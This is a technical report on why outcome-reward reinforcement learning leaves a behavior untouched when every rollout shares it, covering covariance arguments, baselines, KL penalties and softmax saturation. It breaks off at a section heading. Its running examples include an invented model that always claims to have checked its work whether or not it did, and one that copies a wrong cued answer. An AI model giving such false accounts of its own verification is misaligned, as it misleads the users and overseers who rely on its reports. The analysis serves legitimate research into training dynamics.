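# Why outcome-reward reinforcement learning cannot remove behaviors present in every rollout

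## How does outcome-reward reinforcement learning change a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to write. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on how an attempt turned out, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. Training with outcome rewards has become standard for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO*. The model learns only from differences between its own attempts. If a behavior appears in every attempt, there are no attempts without it for comparison, so the scores can't show whether it helped or hurt.

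### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The network first computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each token $k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

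$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With only two candidate tokens, a token whose logit is higher by 2 has a probability of about 88 percent, and one whose logit is higher by 7 has a probability of about 99.9 percent. No finite difference gives 100 percent. The probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

Pretraining sets the initial values of these probabilities. The network starts from random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024), expresses all the stages of training as one formula in which only the source of the text and the weight on each token change. In pretraining the weight is always 1, so every token in the corpus becomes more likely,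 whatever its quality. A model at this stage continues documents but does not reliably answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same arithmetic, again with a weight of 1, to a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. The choice of examples determines which responses become more likely, as the reward does later in reinforcement learning. In both stages the text comes from outside the model, so a developer who dislikes some habit can write examples without it. Training will raise the probability of those examples even if the model would almost never have produced them. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on text it generates itself.

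The order of training varies in practice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a range of recipes. The open model Tülu 3 was trained in three stages, first on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts. The leading models of 2026 went through many alternating rounds of training. In nearly all of these recipes, reinforcement learning starts with a model that already has established behaviors.

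### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the company DeepSeek-AI, describes a large training run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In each step, the model writes 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. A rollout is a complete attempt, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer. A program then scores all 512 rollouts. For a math problem, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. It also checks, with equal weight, that the reasoning is between the right tags. The score does not depend on what the reasoning contains. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

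Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts for a question end in the right answer and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average score, 0.25, is the baseline. Subtracting it from a rollout's score gives that rollout's advantage, which is +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage.

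The policy gradient, the direction in which the update moves the parameters, expresses this in one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for the average reward, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a rollout. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which gives each rollout a probability for a given prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the rollouts the model produces, weighted by how often each occurs. A kind of rollout that the model produces once in a million attempts therefore makes up a millionth of the terms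 in the average, and a kind it never produces is absent from it.

The log probability of a rollout is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward for the whole rollout affects every token in it. In the method that DeepSeek uses, all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage. *RISE* (2026) points out that this signal cannot separate helpful reasoning steps from irrelevant or harmful ones. A pointless detour in a correct rollout gets the same upward push as the step that solved the problem. This averages out only over many rollouts, if the detour appears in wrong attempts as often as in right ones.

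Algorithms used in practice add to the plain formula, mainly with a clip that limits how far one batch of rollouts can shift a token's probability. According to Lambert, they take the same step as the plain formula within that limit.

### Three baselines

Without a baseline, rewarding right answers with 2 and wrong answers with 1 would push up the probability of every sampled rollout, including the wrong ones. Training would still improve the model on average, because right answers would get a stronger push, but the updates would be much noisier.

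Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ removes much of that noise and leaves the average update as it was. The reason is short. The probabilities of all possible rollouts for a prompt add up to one, and no change in the parameters can alter that sum. If every rollout gets the same push, each as often as it occurs, the pushes cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

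*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) adds a condition for practical estimates: the baseline for a rollout must be independent of that rollout's own reward.

The group average used as the baseline in the example above comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 become about +1.73 and −0.58. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The group average includes the rollout's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but the effect is mild. Leaving that reward out would only multiply the unscaled advantages by a constant, which is 16/15 for a group of 16. Dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces a more serious bias, as *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and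 colleagues, 2025) proves.

Their own method takes the average over the whole batch, typically a thousand rollouts or more from many different prompts, so it works even with a single rollout per prompt. If half of the batch is correct, each rollout on a question where every rollout fails gets an advantage of −0.5 before rescaling, instead of the zero that the group average would give. The update from that question is then noise that averages to zero, by the same cancellation as above.

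Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a value network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. The advantage can then differ from token to token, rising where the predicted reward improves and falling where it worsens. But the value network learns from the same model's rollouts, so it gets no more examples of a missing behavior than the averages do.

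### The KL penalty

Many runs also charge the model for drifting. The developers keep a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually from the start of reinforcement learning, and training maximizes the average reward minus a cost:

$$J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

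The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average difference between the log-probability the model assigns to its own rollouts and the log-probability the reference model assigns to them. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with his book that two models from 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, train with no penalty toward a reference model. The penalty is separate from the outcome reward, and its effect on a habit depends on whether the reference model has the habit too.

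### Two habits

This report uses two invented examples. In the first, a model that solves math problems always writes that it has checked its work, whether or not it has. The reward depends only on the final answer, which this sentence does not affect, so the habit is reward-neutral: a rollout scores the same with or without it. Rewards may still vary a lot within a group, because some rollouts get the algebra right and others do not. If real checking catches errors, the reward may also favor real checking. The model's claim would then be true more often, although training had not selected for its truth.

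In the second case, each prompt contains a cue to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a colleague got 42, and the model always copies that answer. This is a penalized habit, because a rollout without it could score higher. But as long as every rollout copies the cue, every rollout scores 0. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, describe trying to reverse an existing behavior as a typical case in which rewards hardly vary and the gradient nearly disappears.

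Training affects the two habits differently only once a rollout lacks one of them. A rollout that ignores the cue and solves the problem gets a large positive advantage, so the update makes ignoring the cue more likely. A rollout that omits the sentence about checking gets an advantage that depends on its algebra and is, on average, the same as that of the other rollouts.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the outcome reward did not penalize. For the next model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted slightly lower performance in return for readable text. Because the mixing was occasional, its amount varied between rollouts, so the new reward could favor those with less of it. If every rollout had mixed the languages to the same degree, the new reward would have been the same for all of them, and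 subtracting the baseline would have canceled it out.

### The claim

Outcome reward neither removes nor strengthens a habit that every rollout shares. Because no rollout lacks the habit, there is no reward difference between having it and lacking it to produce a gradient for or against it, whether the reward penalizes the habit or ignores it. This claim is exact under two conditions. First, the exception rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a rollout lacks the habit, must be zero. Second, the model's contexts must share no parameters, so that updating the probabilities after one piece of text doesn't change the probabilities after any other.

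Real models meet neither condition. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the exception rate of a habit like these is very small but never zero. The exact rate affects whether any exceptions are likely to appear during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts in training. A run of that length would contain about five exceptions at a steady rate of one in a million, and most likely none at one in a billion.

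The condition on parameters describes the tabular case, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines as having one parameter for each pair of state and action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Practical language models use the same parameters to produce the probabilities in every context, so what a model learns in one context can change its behavior in another.

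Outcome-reward reinforcement learning can make a behavior more likely in a situation where the model never tried it during that training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working and another tool works instead. They then used reinforcement learning on nine such pairings of obstacle and tool. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine, so rewards on that pairing could not favor switching. The probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points, because the model had learned from the other pairings to change tools after a failure.

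## Why does a habit shared by every rollout get no push from reward?

In the tabular case, each possible complete rollout for a single prompt is a separate option with its own logit. The effect of reward on a habit is then the product of how much the habit varies among the rollouts and how much the reward differs between rollouts with the habit and rollouts without it. When every rollout has the habit, the variation is zero, so the product is zero however much the habit lowers the reward.

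### The covariance formula

The result is simplest for the natural policy gradient, a version of the update that measures a step by how far the model's probabilities move and not by how far its parameters move. For a softmax choice among fixed options, this update gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show:

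$$\dot{\pi}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar{r}\big]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of rollout $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over everything the model might write for this prompt, and the dot means rate of change. A rollout that scores above average becomes more common at a rate proportional to its current probability.

To get the frequency $p$ of a habit, add up this equation over all the rollouts that have it. Let $r_H$ be the average reward of rollouts with the habit and $r_N$ the average reward of rollouts without it. Since $\bar{r} = p\,r_H + (1-p)\,r_N$, the sum is

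$$\dot{p} = p\,(r_H - \bar{r}) = p(1-p)\,(r_H - r_N) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, r)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a rollout with the habit and 0 for one without. The covariance measures how far the habit and the reward go together. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of $h$. It is 0.25 when half the rollouts have the habit, about 0.01 when 99 percent do, and zero when all do.

At $p = 1$, $r_N$ is the reward that rollouts without the habit would get if there were any. Even if it were 1 and $r_H$ were 0, $\dot{p}$ would be zero. The rate is also zero at any frequency if $r_H = r_N$. The sentence about checking gets no push for two separate reasons, since every rollout contains it and it doesn't affect the reward. The copied answer gets no push only because every rollout copies it, so it would get one as soon as some rollouts ignored the cue.

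The ordinary policy gradient is also zero in this case. For a choice between two options, it multiplies the reward difference by the square of $p(1-p)$, so it is even weaker when $p$ is near 0 or 1. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this form for GRPO, with the difference in average advantage in place of the difference in reward. They point out that training that starts at a probability of exactly 0 or 1 stays there. Their experiments test the other factor, the reward difference, by training a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores. Accuracy rose when the corrupted grader was still better than chance and fell when it was worse than chance.

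The covariance depends only on whether the habit and the reward occur together, not on whether the habit causes the reward. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names. As "Alice" it answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. At first it used each name about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. The reward did not depend on the name, yet the probability of "Alice" rose to nearly 100 percent because Alice's responses scored higher. Every response began with "I am" under either name, so those words had no covariance with the reward.

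### The comparison with fixed genes

Biologists have a general formula for this, which George Price published in the 1970s. If $z$ is some trait and $w$ is an individual's relative number of offspring, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

In the Price equation, the covariance term measures selection, and the second term, transmission, measures systematic differences between parents and their offspring. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness against the trait. If the trait does not vary, there is no selection, however steep the slope would be.

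A gene variant is "fixed" when every member of a population carries it. Even if another variant would double the number of offspring, selection cannot favor it until mutation or migration introduces it. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the same mathematics to learning algorithms. Frank notes that there is little opportunity to shift the parameters' average in any direction where they vary little.

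Price's equation is true by definition. Its $w$ is whatever growth actually occurred, so it holds for every possible update and predicts nothing by itself, as Gardner stresses. The replicator equation adds the assumption that a rollout's growth depends only on its own reward relative to the average. Shared parameters break that assumption, because rewards on other prompts also affect the rollout's growth.

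New variants also arise differently in language models than in populations. A model always assigns some small probability to the alternatives to a habit, and random sampling determines whether any of them appear among the rollouts. A habit can therefore appear in all 512 rollouts of a sample even though the model can still produce alternatives.

### A group of eight with a neutral habit

The same result appears in the arithmetic of a single group. Suppose the model writes 8 rollouts for a math problem, 5 right and 3 wrong, and all 8 contain the sentence about checking. The average reward is 0.625, so each right rollout has an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. Let $g$ be the direction in parameter space that makes the sentence more likely, and assume for now that it is the same in all 8 rollouts. The total push on the sentence is

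$$5 \times 0.375\,g \;-\; 3 \times 0.625\,g \;=\; 1.875\,g - 1.875\,g \;=\; 0$$

The algebra does get a push from reward, because it differs between the right and wrong rollouts. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero for any split, not just 5 to 3. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem, and dividing the advantages by the standard deviation doesn't change it.

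Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the training dynamics unchanged, as the research group Geodesic notes in its 2026 analysis of a toy model. Deducting half a point from every rollout that contains the sentence would therefore have no effect in this group of rollouts, since all of them contain it.

Now suppose that one of the 5 right rollouts omits the sentence, and that there is no deduction. The advantages are the same, but the sentence now appears in only 4 right rollouts and 3 wrong ones:

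$$4 \times 0.375 - 3 \times 0.625 = -0.375$$

The one rollout without the sentence has an advantage of +0.375. Now that the group includes rollouts with and without the sentence, the update makes the sentence less likely. The advantages of the seven rollouts with the sentence sum to −0.375. Dividing that by 8 gives −0.047, which matches the covariance formula for this sample: $\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times (\tfrac{4}{7} - 1)$.

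For a neutral habit, the direction of this push depends on chance. If the rollout without the sentence had been one of the 3 wrong ones, the total over the other 7 would have been +0.625, and the update would have made the sentence more likely. With a success rate of 5 in 8, the rollout without the sentence is right 5 times for every 3 times it is wrong, so the pushes average to zero. With the half-point deduction, the updates would on average favor rollouts without the sentence.

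### A group of eight with a penalized habit

In the second example, all 8 rollouts copy the wrong answer from the prompt. Every reward is 0, so the average and all the advantages are 0 too. Reward gives no push to the habit or to anything else in these rollouts. If the run uses a KL penalty, that penalty then dominates the update from this prompt, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found.

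If one rollout ignores the cue and solves the problem, the average reward rises to 0.125, so that rollout gets an advantage of +0.875 and the 7 others get −0.125 each. If it ignores the cue but makes a mistake in the algebra, its reward is also 0, and every advantage in the group stays at 0. For a penalized habit like this one, learning therefore depends on the fraction of rollouts that ignore the cue times the fraction of those that succeed.

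Razin and colleagues prove a version of this result that does not need the tabular assumption. For a single prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the output and on how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. If one rollout in a million ignores the cue and scores 1, the standard deviation is about 0.001, so the bound is about 0.01 times the constant. The bound is loose, since the covariance in the same case is about one in a million, but it holds for a real network. It covers only the gradient from that prompt, so training on other prompts can still change how the model behaves on this one.

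Razin and colleagues explain why optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, don't fix the weak signal from prompts with uniform rewards. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and these prompts still contribute almost nothing to it compared with the others.

Groups with identical rewards are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, a group of $G$ rollouts is all right or all wrong with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes. For a group of 8, that is 2.4 percent at a success rate of 62.5 percent, and 92 percent at a success rate of 99 percent. In one setup for training agents, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40 percent of the rollouts in a batch had an advantage of zero. Developers can get fewer such groups by choosing problems of medium difficulty. But a habit shared by every rollout still gets no push when rewards differ,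 as with the sentence about checking in the group with 5 right and 3 wrong.

### Where the cancellation is only approximate

The sum in the neutral example was exactly zero because $g$ was the same in every rollout. If two rollouts begin with the same words, the gradients for those words are also identical, because the model wrote them in the same context. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) works through an example with one right and one wrong rollout, where the reward signal on the shared opening cancels exactly.

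According to the same work, a small net push on the shared habit can remain in larger groups if the algorithm divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose the 5 right rollouts have 200 tokens each and the 3 wrong ones have 400. The positive pushes on the habit then add up to 0.0094 and the negative ones to 0.0047, so half of the positive push survives because the right rollouts happen to be shorter.

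A habit that appears later in the text has a different gradient in each rollout, because the preceding text differs. In the example, the sentence about checking follows sound algebra in 5 rollouts and faulty algebra in 3. *SALT* (2026) splits each rollout's gradient into a part common to the group and a remainder. Subtracting the average reward removes the common part exactly, so only the remainders affect the model. Here they would make the sentence slightly more likely after sound algebra and slightly less likely after faulty algebra.

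Over enough samples, these pushes also average out if the habit is neutral. After any piece of algebra, a rollout that omits the sentence has the same expected advantage as one that includes it, so the pushes cancel in each context. When every rollout in a run includes the sentence, there are no pushes from rollouts that omit it to help cancel the others. The remaining pushes are small, because softmax makes the gradient on a nearly certain choice close to zero.

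How much the gradients differ between contexts depends on the network. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) express the effect of training on one rollout on the probability of another as the product of the learning rate, the overlap between the two rollouts' gradients, and the advantage of the first. They trained small models on math problems and found that the effect on problems outside the batch grew during training, which they take as a sign that the gradients of different problems were becoming more alike. Greater similarity would make the cancellation within a group more complete, and would also make training on one problem affect others more.

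### Other baselines

The cancellation in the groups of eight depended on subtracting the group average, so it might not occur with a different baseline. The table gives the sum of the advantages over the 8 rollouts in each example, assuming that half of all rollouts in the batch are correct and that the critic (the value network used in PPO) accurately predicts the average reward for each prompt.

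| Baseline | Checking sentence (5 right, 3 wrong) | Copied answer (8 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | 0 |
| Group average | 0 | 0 |
| Batch average of 0.5 | +1 | −4 |
| Accurate critic | 0 | 0 |

Three of the sums are not zero, but they do not amount to selection. Consider the model's choice between showing the habit and not showing it. With a softmax over these two options, a rollout that has the habit pushes the habit's logit, relative to the alternative, by its advantage times $1-p$. A rollout that lacks the habit pushes it by minus its advantage times $p$. Weighting each by how often it occurs, with any baseline $b$ that is the same for both, gives

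$$p\,(1-p)(r_H - b) \;-\; (1-p)\,p\,(r_N - b) \;=\; p(1-p)(r_H - r_N)$$

The baseline drops out. At $p = 1$, even the push from a single sample is zero, because the factor $1-p$, which is then 0, multiplies the +5, the +1 and the −4.

The choice of baseline matters when $p$ is slightly below 1 and the sample contains no exceptions. With no baseline and rewards of 0 and 1, every success makes everything in it a little more likely, including the shared habit, so leaving out the baseline tends to entrench the habit. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behavior. A low baseline makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, and a high baseline makes it less likely to. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports a related effect in language models, where updates from successful rollouts alone mostly raised the probability of formatting and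 other template-like tokens. GRPO, which also lowers the probability of failed rollouts, shifted the gains toward nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning.

With a batch average, advantages sum to zero over the whole batch instead of over each group, so they still cancel for a habit present in every rollout of the batch. The copied answer appears only on prompts with a cue, where the sum of −4 does push against it, very weakly. But the same −4 applies to everything else in those 8 rollouts, including any correct steps. It would also apply to a problem that was simply too hard, with no habit involved, because the sum measures how difficult the prompt is compared with the rest of the batch.

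*BV-Blend* (2026) proposes using a prompt's past results as part of the baseline, so that a group with identical rewards can still produce an update. But if the model has always copied the cue, its past results on the prompt are also zeros, so the advantages stay at zero.

Adding a critic doesn't solve this, since it learns from the same rollouts. On prompts with a cue, it learns to predict a reward of 0, which is what the model gets. In the neutral example, its prediction depends on the algebra. Nothing in training teaches it to change that prediction when the sentence about checking appears, because the sentence appears in every rollout. Razin and colleagues prove that their bound also holds for PPO at the start of each iteration, with the expected reward as the baseline.

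*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) gives theoretical support for using an accurate baseline. It shows that natural policy gradient training on sampled actions can be certain to reach the best policy eventually when the baseline is the expected reward. This baseline keeps the model from committing too early to whatever it samples first, so it can still sample better options. But the baseline supplies no information about an option until the model samples it, and how long that takes depends on the exception rate.

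### How often does an exception appear?

If each rollout lacks the habit with probability $\varepsilon$, a group of $G$ contains at least one rollout without it with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^G$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a group of 16, that is 1.6 percent. In the other 98.4 percent of groups, every rollout has the habit, so there is nothing to compare it against.

Most of those groups still change the model. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability that a group has mixed rewards but lacks a given rare kind of correct rollout. Suppose that 1 rollout in 1,000 is free of the habit, and that half of all rollouts are correct, with or without it. Then 1 rollout in 2,000 is both correct and free of the habit. By their formula, 99.2 percent of groups of 16 update the model but contain no such rollout.

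An exception rate of one in a thousand still produces many exceptions over a whole run. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, produces about 4.1 million rollouts. If the rate stayed constant, about 4,100 of them would be exceptions at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and about 41 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ the expected number is 0.4, and the chance that the run contains none is about 66 percent.

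These rates are fairly close in logits. In a choice between two tokens, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ corresponds to a logit difference of about 7, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ to a difference of about 16. At either rate, a developer who reads a hundred rollouts has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing an exception, so a habit with thousands of exceptions per run and a habit with probably none can both look universal.

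## How fast can reward remove a habit that is almost universal?

Reward can remove a habit that has rare exceptions if the exceptions score higher, but the time it takes to make them as common as the habit is inversely proportional to their initial rate. If exceptions start out ten times rarer, reward takes about ten times as long, while supervised fine-tuning on examples of the exception takes only slightly longer.

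### Softmax saturation

Suppose that at one point in a rollout the model either shows the habit or does something else, and that a single parameter $u$ sets the probability of each. This parameter is the log-odds of the exception:

$$u = \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Even odds correspond to $u = 0$, and the rarer the exception, the lower $u$ is.

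Let $\Delta$ be the average reward of an exception minus the average reward of a rollout with the habit. For the sentence about checking, $\Delta$ is zero. For the copied answer, which always scores 0, $\Delta$ is the fraction of cue-ignoring rollouts that go on to solve the problem. In these terms, the earlier formula for a choice between two options gives the gradient of the average reward:

$$\frac{dJ}{du} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta$$

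The factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is both the variance of the habit and the slope of the softmax curve. When one rollout in a thousand is an exception, this slope is only about 0.001. The flattening of the curve is called softmax saturation. Raising $u$ by 1 always multiplies the odds of the exception by about 2.7, but here that only raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.27 percent, so the average reward hardly changes and the gradient is small.

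If training follows this gradient in small steps and $\Delta$ stays constant, the time to reach even odds is

$$T_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + 2\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\Delta}$$

One unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the exception follows the gradient of $\ln\varepsilon$ instead, which is $1-\varepsilon$. That is close to 1 when the exception is rare, so there is no saturation at the start, and the time is

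$$T_{\text{SFT}} = 1 + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

| Exception rate at the start | Log-odds | Time with reward ($\Delta = 1$) | Time with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | about 1,000,000 | 14.8 |

With $\Delta = 0.1$, reward would take ten times as long. If the habit and the exception each have their own logit, as tokens do in a language model, all the times in the table halve, because one logit falls while the other rises. How far one step moves the log-odds varies between real networks, so the comparisons across rows and columns are more informative than the absolute numbers.

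A developer tracking the habit would see almost no change for nine tenths of the run, then a sudden collapse. If the exception rate starts at 0.1 percent, it rises to about 0.2 percent after 500 units, 1 percent after 900 and 10 percent after 1,000. It reaches 50 percent 13 units later.

### Waiting for exceptions

The gap between 1,013 units and 8 comes entirely from how often the model produces an exception. Suppose exceptions score 1, the habit scores 0 and there is no baseline. Then only exceptions move the parameter, and each one pushes $u$ by $1-\varepsilon$, just as it would in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore needs as many exceptions as fine-tuning needs examples. With 1,000 texts per step and a learning rate of 1, that is about 7,900. Fine-tuning processes them in 8 steps, but at the start of reinforcement learning only one rollout in each batch is an exception.

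Punishing the habit directly doesn't avoid this problem. A rollout that has the habit and an advantage of −1 raises $u$ by only $\varepsilon$, while an exception with an advantage of +1 raises it by $1-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it takes about a thousand punished rollouts to match one rewarded exception. Lowering the habit's logit by one unit would reduce its probability only from 99.9 to 99.73 percent, because its logit is far above the alternative's. With a group average as the baseline, even this small increase in $u$ disappears in groups where every rollout copies the cue.

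GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 where one exception scores 1 and the other 15 rollouts score 0, this raises the exception's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87. Training is about four times faster while exceptions are rare, but the time needed to remove the habit still grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

The natural policy gradient, which gave the replicator equation, removes saturation from the exact update. Under it, $u$ rises at the constant rate $\Delta$, so at $\Delta = 1$ an exception rate of one in a million takes about 14 units of time to reach one half. This calculation averages over everything the model might write. With sampled rollouts, the method cannot amplify exceptions when the batch contains none.

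A habit that came from earlier reward training is also slow to undo. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) analyzes a choice between two options. The first option is rewarded for $n$ exact policy gradient updates, and then the rewards are swapped. The paper proves that policy gradient needs at least $n$ more updates to return to the starting probabilities. Updates that raise the log probability of the better option, as supervised fine-tuning does, need only about $\log n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a learning rate of 1, the bound for these updates is below 10.

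Their faster update requires knowing which option is better before the model tries it. A developer who knew that a habit was worse than the alternative could write examples without it. They also analyzed the escort transform, which replaces the exponentials in softmax with powers of the raw scores. This weakens saturation, but undoing $n$ updates still takes at least $n$ updates.

### More than one alternative

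With more than two options, the time also depends on how the alternatives compare with each other. When one option has nearly all the probability, theorists say the policy is near a corner, because the possible probabilities of three options form a triangle, and at each corner one option is certain. Agarwal and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax training with exact gradients eventually reaches the best policy. To bound the time, however, they had to add a penalty on small probabilities, which keeps the gradient from vanishing near a bad corner.

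In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a bound without that penalty. For a single choice among fixed options with rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward after $t$ steps falls short of the best possible by at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best option's lowest probability during training. If $c$ is 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing for the first million steps. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than $1/t$, so only the constants in the bound could be improved.

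Their simulations show how much the constants matter. In one, three options had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 percent, and training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, training needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from a policy that almost always chose a worse option.

In both cases the model initially chose the worst option almost every time, and that option's probability fell quickly. But the logit of each option changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the more common alternative grew faster. In the slow run that was the second-best option, which ended up with nearly all the probability. The best option became rarer than it had been at the start, and from then on the reward difference between the two was only 0.1.

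A model that stops copying the cue could get stuck in the same way. If it sometimes guesses from the form of the question, and does so more often than it works the problem out, reward may first replace copying with guessing. How long the guessing lasts depends on how rare full solutions have become and how much better they score than guesses.

In a five-option example with a bad start, Mei and colleagues found that training spent about 8 million steps near a suboptimal corner. It was much faster with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more options. In the choice between habit and exception, a bonus with weight $\tau$ adds this term to the gradient on $u$:

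$$\tau\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The bonus term contains the same factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so it does not remove saturation, but it doesn't depend on $\Delta$. With $\tau = 0.2$, the value they used, and an exception rate of 0.001, the bonus pushes 1.4 times as hard as reward does at $\Delta = 1$, and 14 times as hard at $\Delta = 0.1$. It therefore helps most where the options have similar rewards.

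The bonus also changes where training ends. The log-odds settle at $\Delta/\tau$, so at $\tau = 0.2$, 99.3 percent of rollouts lack the habit if $\Delta = 1$, but only 62 percent if $\Delta = 0.1$. In this two-option case, the bonus would bring a habit that doesn't affect reward, such as the sentence about checking, down to half of rollouts. But a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at each step, and most of the probability that an entropy bonus spreads goes to useless ones.

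### Tests on language models

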